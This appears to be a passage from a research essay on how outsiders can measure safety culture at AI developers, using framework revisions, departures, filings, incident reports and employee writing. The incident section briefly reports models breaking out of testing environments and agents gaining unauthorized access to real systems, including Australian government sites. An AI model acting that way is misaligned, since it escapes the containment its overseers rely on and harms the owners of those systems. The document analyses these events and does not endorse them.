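The 75 per cent excludes new commitments, of which developers added 173. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up 48 per cent of all changes. This count is generous, because a new sentence about what a company "may" do is also an addition. Still, the 75 per cent does not mean that frameworks are shrinking. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, weakened, removed or relocated 11 commitments and added 57.

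Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70 per cent) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 per cent). If developers were equally open about both, a standard test puts the chance of a gap this large at about 2 per cent. But the test treats every change as independent, and a single team may have written the account that covers dozens of them.

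Comparing changes within each revision avoids part of this problem. In seven of the eight revisions, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Some of the seven are also poor evidence. OpenAI's revision contains only two strengthenings, and the gap in Anthropic's version 3.0 is two percentage points.

The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, at 33 per cent for weakenings and 30 per cent for strengthenings. Developers therefore mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often. But they more often left out the direction or substance of a weakening than of a strengthening, partially announcing 37 per cent of weakenings and 22 per cent of strengthenings. A sentence such as "We adjusted our schedule" can describe a change in either direction, and developers seem more likely to write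 such sentences when they have loosened the schedule.

### How reliable the coding is

Zhu wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding. To check the results, Zhu had Claude models recode all 710 rows three times and two other Claude models code a sample of fifty.

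The coders agreed almost completely on which changes were material and whether a commitment had become weaker. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. The two other models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Researchers conventionally require at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were between announced and partially announced. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that boundary, so it is the least secure of the main findings.

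The lenient rate also depends heavily on how generously a coder reads a vague sentence. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. A researcher tracking one figure over time should probably use the strict rate.

Claude may have favoured Anthropic, its developer, when coding the company's documents. Anthropic's two revisions have a combined strict rate of 62 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the other six. The small gap suggests no strong bias, but nobody knows what an impartial coder would have found. Zhu has released the sample of fifty with its instructions, so two research assistants could test this in a few days.

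It is not yet clear whether 64 per cent is high, because Zhu had no comparison group. Knowing the rate for banks' risk policies or airlines' safety manuals would help. If those industries also leave two-thirds of changes unidentified, the figure reflects how companies write changelogs more than anything particular to AI developers.

### Scores that grade one version

Most assessments of frameworks grade the text at one point in time. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave each framework one of seven scores between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that companies could close many of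 the gaps without new scientific advances.

Three of the 65 criteria concern culture: the "tone from the top", risk culture, and how freely staff can speak up. Together they make up 2.5 per cent of the total score. xAI received 50 per cent for tone partly because of the sentence "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". NVIDIA received 75 per cent for risk culture because its framework describes safety drills, interviews with engineers, and risk-aware practices in daily work. Anthropic and G42 each received 90 per cent for how freely staff can speak up, based on promises of measures such as anonymous reporting.

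These scores measure espoused values and written procedures. A company could quickly raise its score by adding a paragraph about drills, while one that held drills without mentioning them would get no credit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Yet xAI has the second-highest culture score of the twelve.

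Other instruments cover more than frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes an AI Safety Index. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe used 33 indicators in six domains. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have published since 2023, scores how much developers disclose about their models. Developers can rank differently depending on the instrument. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent.

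Scores from successive editions of an index may not be comparable. The transparency index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Zhu cites the index as evidence that transparency declined after an initial improvement. But the 2025 edition also introduced new indicators and covered companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Adding companies can change the average even if the other companies' scores stay the same, and new indicators can lower a company's score even if it discloses exactly what it did before.

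Suppose a developer meets 58 of 100 indicators. The next year, the index drops 30 indicators, 24 of which the developer met, and adds 30 harder ones, of which it meets 6. Its score is now 58 − 24 + 6 = 40. The developer has lost 18 points without changing anything. There are good reasons to replace indicators that have become too easy or irrelevant, but the new total doesn't measure the same thing as the old one. Survey researchers have the same problem when they reword a questionnaire.

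Researchers can apply the 2026 criteria to a framework from 2024, but they can't go back and survey the staff of 2024 with a new question. Every edition of an index should therefore rescore the older documents, or at least report a core of unchanged indicators for the same companies. For example, SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, covered all public documents, including system cards, while its second covers only frameworks, so a lower score in the second doesn't show that a company got worse. Stelling and colleagues now intend to keep their method fixed. Their published score for Anthropic is still for version 2.2 of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

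### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and the European Union both regulate revisions to safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to review their frameworks at least once a year (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation). A developer that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Zhu's six dimensions could serve as a definition, though Zhu applies them to single commitments and the law refers to the whole framework.

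A developer may redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must normally describe what kind of material it has removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

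The European rules require more detail but give the public less. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts prepared, requires signatories to give each update a version number, a date, and a changelog describing "how and why" the framework has changed. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. METR quotes a further clause under which signatories publish a summary of their framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

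The code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, but a developer can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying obligations were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The California law should give researchers a dated text and a stated reason for every revision the developer considers material. Its publication rules include nothing about keeping the old version online, so someone has to archive it. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy. Readers can see a changelog for all four versions but can't check it against the earlier texts.

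Neither set of rules requires a developer to list each changed commitment, so a developer can explain the purpose of a revision without identifying half its effects. The strict silent revision rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before the California law took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made matters worse, but they give no sign that it helped. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A redline would meet most of that requirement, though readers would still have to judge the direction of each edit.

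The AI Office could calculate the rate for every signatory from the documents it receives. Under the code, signatories must also assess at least once a year whether they have followed their framework, and record any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them. These records could be more useful than the rate for studying culture, because five years of them from one developer would show which promises its staff found hard to keep. The clause on notifying the AI Office covers frameworks and their updates but does not mention these assessments, so the office may have to ask for them.

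### What a text can show about culture

Because a framework is an artifact, a researcher can infer a change in safety culture from its wording only by assuming that the developer's staff handle danger roughly as the framework describes, or that their habits and the text change together. Critics who cite a deleted clause as proof that the culture has worsened make this assumption, as do companies that cite a new clause as proof that it has improved.

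The premise can fail when formal rules are decoupled from what people actually do. In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt the structures outsiders expect of them because this brings legitimacy and resources. These structures often don't fit the work, so following them strictly would interfere with it. But an organization that abandoned them would lose support, so it keeps them formally in place while people work in other ways. Managers avoid inspecting the gap too closely and trust staff to do their jobs properly.

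The history of the frameworks fits the first part of this argument. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA issued their first frameworks within about two weeks in February 2025, and xAI issued a draft. At a summit in Seoul the year before, companies had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, which took place that month. The timing shows that outside expectations affected when the documents appeared, but not that staff ignore them, because a company can adopt a rule under pressure and then follow it.

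Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organization scholar, argued in his 1989 book *The Organization of Hypocrisy* that organizations face demands they can't all meet, so they satisfy some people with talk, others with decisions and others with action. Strong promises may even make it easier to act differently, because they reassure critics. If Brunsson is right, an AI developer could adopt a stricter safety framework while becoming less careful in practice.

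If a developer weakens a clause on pre-release testing, the change could mean at least four things, and a researcher would need different evidence for each.

| How text and practice are related | What the weaker clause suggests | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff follow the text | Teams will test less from now on | Shorter or later tests after the revision |
| The text follows practice | Teams had already begun to test less | Shorter or later tests before the revision |
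| The two are decoupled | Nothing about testing | No change in tests around that date |
| Promises stand in for action | The company has less need to reassure outsiders | Less outside pressure before the revision, and tests that stay the same or improve |

Some of this evidence is public in system cards. Stelling and colleagues mention a case that may belong in the second row. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. xAI may have removed them because Grok 4 exceeded them, but the order of events doesn't establish this, and the thresholds came from a draft.

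Zhu thinks decoupling explains why weakenings are less visible than strengthenings. An organization that wants to look good would describe what it adds and say little about what it loosens. Structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps people from seeing the whole, would also leave gaps in a changelog, but it would not explain why they favour the company. Zhu does not infer intent, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

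The argument is reasonable, but it concerns the gap between two documents, the framework and the account of its revision, whereas Meyer and Rowan wrote about the gap between documents and work. A developer could test its models carefully even though its changelogs are evasive, or publish a redline showing every change to rules that nobody follows.

The new laws could also change how closely texts and practice match. Developers in California now risk fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. This gives them a reason to follow the text more closely, but also to delete promises that staff still keep, in case staff later fail to keep them. If lawyers had deleted many such promises, the share of weakenings should have risen, but it fell from 78 per cent in the six traced revisions before January 2026 to 72 per cent in the six after. Twelve revisions are too few to rule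 out a modest effect, so researchers should ask who requested a deletion before they interpret it.

The European code may affect culture scores in a similar way. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and many will probably add a passage about it to their frameworks. Scores based on text would then rise across the industry, whether or not anyone works differently.

Changelogs can still provide some direct evidence of culture, because staff write them repeatedly and have considerable freedom over what to include. If a developer's strict rate stayed near 60 per cent across six revisions and several authors, this would suggest a settled habit in how the company informs outsiders about its safety rules. The habit may be confined to the policy and legal teams, and it would reveal little about the engineers who test models.

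For those engineers, the most useful product of a comparison is a list of questions. Zhu found the highest strict rate, 78 per cent, among commitments on governance, which include those on who oversees decisions. Google DeepMind's three councils, for example, may still meet every week under the same names, or they may have stopped meeting long before their names were removed from the framework. A researcher who can reach former members could ask when the councils last delayed a release, and whether anyone at the company noticed when the names were removed.

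## What departures, testimony, filings and incident reports show

Former employees can sometimes answer questions that a framework leaves open, such as whether an oversight council ever delayed a release. A few have spoken publicly, in resignation posts, essays and testimony to Congress, and journalists have interviewed many more. The law also requires developers to file certain documents and report certain accidents. The people who produced these records wanted to warn the public, tell a story, sell shares or win a lawsuit, so researchers have to allow for those purposes.

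### Five people who left

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint that "safety culture and processes" had come second to products in recent years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on X that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

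Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month earlier. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models. OpenAI had written to senators that summer that it was committed to rigorous safety protocols at every stage of its work, but this general assurance did not address the weaknesses Saunders described.

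In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Neither company had replied when the Associated Press published *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity. He agreed about the danger and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

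A month later, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Robinson argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems afterward guarantees periodic failures, which grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

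That reply has some support. In the same week, OpenAI shelved a launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A researcher should record this rare public case of a launch held back. But it doesn't refute Robinson, because a company can stop for a failed test and still give its staff too little time to decide what to test.

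Two of Robinson's remarks are useful even to a reader who distrusts his conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". If three and a half years of service makes someone a veteran, most of the people who could pass on the habits of 2022 have left or are heavily outnumbered. He also wrote that he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. In a company of thousands, he may have missed them, but a researcher could check how many OpenAI employed each year from the career histories that staff post online.

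### The people nobody hears from

Satisfied employees have little reason to write essays about their employer, and editors have little reason to publish them. Many dissatisfied employees also stay silent, because they still work at the company, want a job at a rival, or have signed agreements not to criticize their employer. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement and risked about $2 million in equity, 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, the whistleblower charity. According to an online post cited by AIWI, such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was releasing people from these terms, and most of those it released would have had no reason to announce it.

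The number of employees who criticise a developer publicly depends on how many people it employs and how freely they can speak, as well as on how worried they are. Imagine a developer with 1,000 employees, 20 per cent of whom think its standards are slipping. If one in a hundred of these worried employees speaks out, the public hears from two people. Three years later, the developer has 4,000 employees and only 10 per cent are worried, but it has dropped its gag clauses and two in a hundred of the worried employees now speak out. The public hears from eight people, four times as many as before, even though the share of staff who are worried has halved.

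Employees' willingness to speak publicly has probably changed several times at AI companies. OpenAI made criticism less risky in 2024 when it removed its non-disparagement terms. California's protections for some AI employees, in force since January 2026, may have had a similar effect, while OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn probably discouraged it. A chart of departures over time would be easier to interpret with these dates marked.

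Departures also come in clusters. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, for varied reasons. One prominent exit may encourage the next and makes it more newsworthy, so four exits in a week are weaker evidence than four exits in separate years.

The selection problem limits what these accounts can show about the workforce as a whole, but it does not make the speakers wrong about what they saw. Leike ran the team whose treatment he complained about, and Robinson supervised the reports he thought were rushed. Kokotajlo had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Two current Anthropic employees also publicly agreed with Coxon, which weakens the objection that only aggrieved former employees say such things.

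A researcher can reduce the bias by starting from a list of everyone who left, not just those who criticized the developer. If 40 people left a developer's testing and alignment teams in a year and three wrote about it, the researcher would contact the other 37. Many will decline, but even a dozen short conversations would help show whether the three were unusual.

### Dating an account by the period it describes

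For a study of change, when a speaker could see what happened matters more than when their account appeared, which is the date most timelines of AI safety disputes use.

| Speaker | Went public | Could observe | Claim about change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI, 2021 to May 2024 | Safety lost priority "over the past years" |
| Kokotajlo | Spring and summer 2024 | OpenAI, 2022 to April 2024 | Staff became less free to publish on risk |
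| Saunders | September 2024 | OpenAI, 2021 to February 2024 | Security was weak for long periods; no clear trend |
| Coxon | September 2026 | OpenAI, then Anthropic, about 2023 to 2026 | Both companies are racing; no clear trend |
| Robinson | October 2026 | OpenAI, spring 2023 to 2026 | The method stayed the same while failures grew |

Dating the accounts by publication suggests crises in 2024 and 2026 with a quiet year between them. The periods they describe overlap most in 2023, when all five people probably worked at one of the two companies. Only Coxon and Robinson could have seen 2025 from inside. That year may therefore look quiet in the press only because the people who saw it had not yet left.

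The table also shows that Leike and Robinson, whom critics tend to cite together, disagree. Leike described a decline, while Robinson described a company that had "thrived by trial and error" and carried on in the same way after its products had become more dangerous. Robinson's complaint is that the assumption about how to handle danger hardly changed. They could both be right about different years or different teams, but researchers should not count their accounts as two reports of the same change.

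To code such accounts, a researcher could work through these steps:

1. Split each account into single claims, such as "my team lacked computing power".
2. For each claim, record the company, the team, the earliest and latest date it could apply to, and whether the speaker saw the event, heard about it or inferred it.
3. Mark whether the claim is about a state ("security was weak") or a change ("security got weaker"). Only the second is direct evidence of change.
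4. Enter the company's reply next to the claim it answers. A reply that answers a different claim counts as no reply.
5. Look for a document or a second witness from the same period, preferably one who doesn't know the first.

Many dates will be vague, and a researcher should report a range rather than guess. Beri and Baker (2026) do this for missing facts in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. Fifteen of the 30 whistleblowers they studied had a postgraduate degree and the education of five was unknown, so they give the share as 50 to 67 per cent. Similarly, if six of 20 claims clearly concern 2023 and another four might, the share for that year is 30 to 50 per cent.

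Coxon's account is particularly hard to code because he worked at two companies and criticized both. Researchers can't count his claims about racing as evidence about just one of them unless he says where he saw the events he describes.

### A collection of whistleblower cases

AIWI has published a collection of six named and 16 anonymous cases, chosen from more than 70. The named cases include Kokotajlo's and extend well beyond the leading AI developers to Facebook, Tesla and Microsoft. Journalists reported the anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026.

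In all six named cases, AIWI found that the person tried internal channels first and that the company later changed something. But these people are well known partly because they had an effect. Beri and Baker acknowledge the same bias in their 1978–2020 sample, which includes only whistleblowers who got their story out, most of them famous. Neither collection would include someone who reported a skipped test to a manager and then gave up.

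How researchers search for cases also affects how many anonymous whistleblowers they find. Only 13 per cent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers reported anonymously, compared with 16 of AIWI's 22, or 73 per cent. AI employees may be more frightened than people in other industries were, but the search methods also differed. Beri and Baker drew on lists of notable whistleblowers, who tend to be named, while AIWI deliberately searched recent news for anonymous ones. Supporting AIWI's statement that anonymous reports are now "far outpacing" public ones therefore requires a consistent search over several years.

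OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five. Researchers can't use these counts to rank the companies, because OpenAI has more staff than most of its rivals and more reporters writing about it. AIWI did not ask any of the companies to corroborate the cases. Some cases, such as the slow start of a data centre project, have little to do with safety culture, and a researcher would have to exclude them before counting.

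In April 2025, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Their account is almost ideal for studying change because it compares two periods on the same measure. They said that testers of an earlier model had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month window, and that some tests had used earlier versions of a model instead of the one released. A researcher can look for test dates and model versions in system cards from both periods. A later section discusses whether shorter tests are worse.

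AIWI also lists a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have leaked information. If staff believe this, they will talk to reporters less, so a drop in leaks in 2027 could have this cause even if safety standards have not improved.

### Reporters as sources

Journalists have had longer and more varied contact with AI developers' staff than any academic. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people for a profile that *MIT Technology Review* published in February 2020. She found that the company worked in secrecy despite professing openness. After the profile, the company refused to speak to her for three years. For her book *Empire of AI* (2025), she held about 300 interviews, more than half of them with some 90 current and former OpenAI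 employees and executives.

Hao's work is the closest thing in the public record to a return visit, because the same observer asked about the same company five years apart. It also contains unusually direct evidence about values. She reports that after her 2020 profile, Altman emailed staff that her criticism of the gap between OpenAI's image and its reality was fair, and suggested adjusting the company's public messaging. The email was written at the time, so memory cannot have altered it.

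But the two projects don't form a panel. In 2020 Hao had OpenAI's cooperation, which probably brought her people who were comfortable speaking with its approval. By 2025 she depended on people willing to talk without its approval. A more negative account in the book could reflect a change for the worse in the company, a different set of informants, or both. Hao could help settle this by publishing how many of her informants worked at OpenAI in each year, without naming them. Reporters could also deposit their notes in an archive that opens after 20 years, if their sources agree.

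News stories usually reveal even less about who their sources are. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. "Many" could mean 30 people or 1,000, and the reporter may have reached them through a few friends who share an opinion. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

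Even an accurate count would not show whether staff are more afraid because their employer has become less careful or because they are applying the same standard as before to a more powerful model. A reporter could do much to separate these explanations by asking both "Would you have released last year's model?" and "Would you release this one?"

Staff also tend to go to the press late. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, then try an official channel, and approach journalists only when that fails. Beri and Baker similarly found that half of first reports went to someone outside the organization, compared with over 80 per cent of last reports. A story published in autumn may therefore describe a dispute from the previous winter. A company with a good internal channel will also produce fewer stories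 than an equally careless company without one.

Reporting is most useful when it supplies a number that others can check. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team that would work on controlling AI smarter than people. The *New Yorker* later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team received about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. This supports Leike's earlier complaint that his team struggled to get computing power. But the pledge covered four years and referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the team lasted less than one year. The low figure therefore doesn't by itself prove that the company would have broken the pledge, though it does suggest that the team had low priority when it competed with others for computing power.

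### Filings and court exhibits

The law requires companies to file some records, and the people who write them are careful about what they claim because false statements can lead to penalties. However, the forms rarely include questions about safety.

The securities filing Anthropic prepared in 2026 before selling shares to the public contains at least one statement about a safety decision. In an amendment of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed five days earlier. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision, but establishing whether it did would take an interview or an internal email. Anthropic had also reported in October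 that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Researchers studying culture can use this figure to date the shift of daily work from engineers to agents.

Companies write such filings for investors. Lawyers list every risk they can think of so that nobody can later sue the company for hiding one, so a warning that competition may put pressure on safety work is not an admission that it has. A filing may also leave out a skipped test that has no effect on revenue. The filings will be more informative when compared over time. If Anthropic adds or drops a risk in 2028, a researcher can compare the two texts as they would two versions of a framework, though there is no baseline from before 2026. Google, Meta and Microsoft have filed for much longer, but for years their AI models were a small part of very large businesses.

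As a nonprofit, OpenAI has to describe its mission each year on a public tax form that an officer signs under penalty of perjury. On the form for 2016, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI technology and to share its plans openly. It dropped the promise of openness within a few years. On the forms for 2022 and 2023, its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need for financial return. On the form for 2024, its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety or financial return.

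The loss of "safely", which critics have read as a sign of decline, is a small piece of evidence about professed values. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also contains a long passage on safety, used almost the same words as the 2024 form, so whoever filled in the form may have copied the charter's best-known sentence. The date of the change is also uncertain, since a form appears many months after the year it covers. The forms contain nothing about how OpenAI makes launch decisions.

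Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in Oakland in 2026. *More and more, and everyone loses* (Wachspress, 2026) describes the trial from outside the courthouse. The case brought out emails from OpenAI's first years, private notes by its president, Greg Brockman, and sworn testimony by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Lawyers chose this material to win an argument about money and control, whereas the NASA records that Vaughan used came from a commission trying to explain an accident. The founders' early emails reveal a good deal about who feared whose control of a powerful future AI, but very little about test results or postponed launches.

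Ilya Sutskever confirmed in testimony that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors, accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying to executives. Executives' honesty affects safety if approval steps depend on it. Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist* reports one such case, in which Altman told the board in 2022 that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but a director who asked for the paperwork found approval for only one. Other documents could confirm or refute this claim because it concerns a specific, dated decision, but it took about three years to become public.

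### Incident and whistleblower reports

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended protecting whistleblowers and creating a system for reporting harmful events, arguing that even perfect policies can't prevent every bad outcome. California's Senate Bill 53 included both measures. New York and the European Union have their own rules.

| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | What the public will see |
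|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymized yearly summaries, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Annual reports from a new state office |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No routine publication of single reports |

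California's first summaries, one of incidents and one of whistleblower reports, are due from January 2027. Because the state will combine and anonymize the figures, they can't show a change at any one company. With so few large developers, a rise from four incidents to nine could come entirely from one of them. Publishing the number of companies that reported anything would help without identifying any of them.

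The legal definitions are also narrow. In California, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, the Associated Press reported. A researcher can learn a lot from such events about how a company contains its models, but some may fall outside the legal definition because nobody was hurt.

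A count of incidents can rise because more things go wrong or because people look harder. OpenAI in 2026 is an example of the second. According to Bot Mutiny, the company was searching 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had notified a sixth Australian government site that its agents had accessed it. Each notification added to the public count that autumn, though the access had happened earlier, and the count would have been lower if the company had never searched.

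A rise in incident reports does not necessarily mean that safety has worsened. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and controllers since 1976 and now receives many times more than in its first years, yet fatal accidents have become much rarer. At an AI developer, a drop in reports after a round of dismissals could be more worrying than a rise, because staff may have become afraid to report.

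Four details would make the counts easier to interpret, and regulators could publish all of them without naming a company:

- the date of each event as well as the date of the report;
- who noticed it first, the developer or an outsider;
- whether it caused harm or someone stopped it in time;
- how the developer found it, for example through routine monitoring or a special search.

If a developer itself finds a growing share of its incidents within days and before they cause harm, that would be a good sign, even if the total number of incidents rose. Reporting incidents mostly after a news story has appeared would be a bad sign.

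Whistleblower figures need the same caution. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief directors every quarter. Researchers could use those briefings to track changes over time, but the law does not require companies to publish them. AIWI has asked developers to release statistics on how often staff use such channels and what happens to their reports. By December 2025, OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy but had not committed to releasing these statistics, according to Transformer, and its channels ran through the legal team that would defend the company. Staff who distrust such a channel are unlikely to use it, so a year with no reports proves little. The European Commission's tool for AI whistleblowers, opened in November 2025, avoids this conflict of interest but also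 provides no public figures for individual companies.

### Measuring culture from email and reviews

Some researchers have tried to measure culture from employees' everyday writing, without questioning them. In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Sameer Srivastava and colleagues (2018) analysed five years of internal email at an American technology company, about 10 million messages among 601 employees. They examined how closely each person's writing style matched that of colleagues, and how the match changed.

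For each employee and month, software sorted the words of sent and received messages into categories, such as swearing, negation or "we". This gives two distributions, *P* for what the employee wrote and *Q* for what colleagues wrote to the employee. The researchers then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½ (*P* + *Q*).

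KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if the two are identical and grows as they become more different, so a lower result means the employee fits in better.

A simple example uses only two categories, cautious words ("might", "wait") and all other words. Cautious words make up 10 per cent of a newcomer's words and 2 per cent of colleagues' words, which gives a divergence of about 0.022. A year later the newcomer's share has fallen to 4 per cent and the divergence to about 0.0025, a ninth of what it was.

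Employees who adapted slowly were more likely to be fired, while those who had fitted in and then drifted away were more likely to resign. The second result is particularly relevant to people like Robinson. A record of this kind could show that someone's language had begun to diverge from their colleagues' a year before they resigned, when they had no essay to justify. It could also help show whether the leaver's language had changed or everyone else's had.

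But the measure captures conformity regardless of what people conform to. In the illustration, a cautious newcomer who stops writing "we should wait" counts as a success. If a whole team gradually drops its cautious words together, every member's fit stays high, so the measure would not detect normalization of deviance. A researcher interested in safety would also need to track the company-wide distribution and read a sample of messages to find out what people had stopped saying.

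Outsiders can't run this study on an AI developer because they don't have access to its email. The developer could run it on its own servers and release only monthly scores, although staff might start writing differently once they knew about it. Anyone can study employees' public writing, such as papers, comments on open code and social media posts, but people choose their words more carefully in public, and company rules on what staff may post can change.

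Reviews on sites such as Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers anonymously, are the one large body of informal writing that outsiders can use. *Duality in Diversity* (Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2020) used them to compare how employees of about 500 public companies described their culture. Companies whose employees disagreed about the culture tended to be less profitable. Donald Sull and colleagues (2020) compared reviews with companies' published values and found no correlation between how prominently a company displayed a value and how well its employees thought it lived up to that value. This decoupling of stated values from practice across many companies is a reason to expect little from a developer's own statements about its culture.

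AI developers are hard to study through employee reviews because so few reviews are relevant. If a company has 200 reviews over five years and one in 20 mentions safety, a researcher has ten relevant reviews, or two a year. Reviewers are also unrepresentative. Ioana Marinescu and colleagues found that people who review voluntarily give more extreme ratings than people whom a site has induced to write a review. Reviews probably show changes in workload or trust in management better than changes in how staff respond to an odd test result.

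### Counting safety staff

Outsiders often count a company's safety staff when they can't observe how much safety matters there. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. In 2024, Kokotajlo estimated for Fortune that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had dropped from about 30 to about 16. AIWI's collection includes a report that xAI's safety organization had two or three people for most of 2025.

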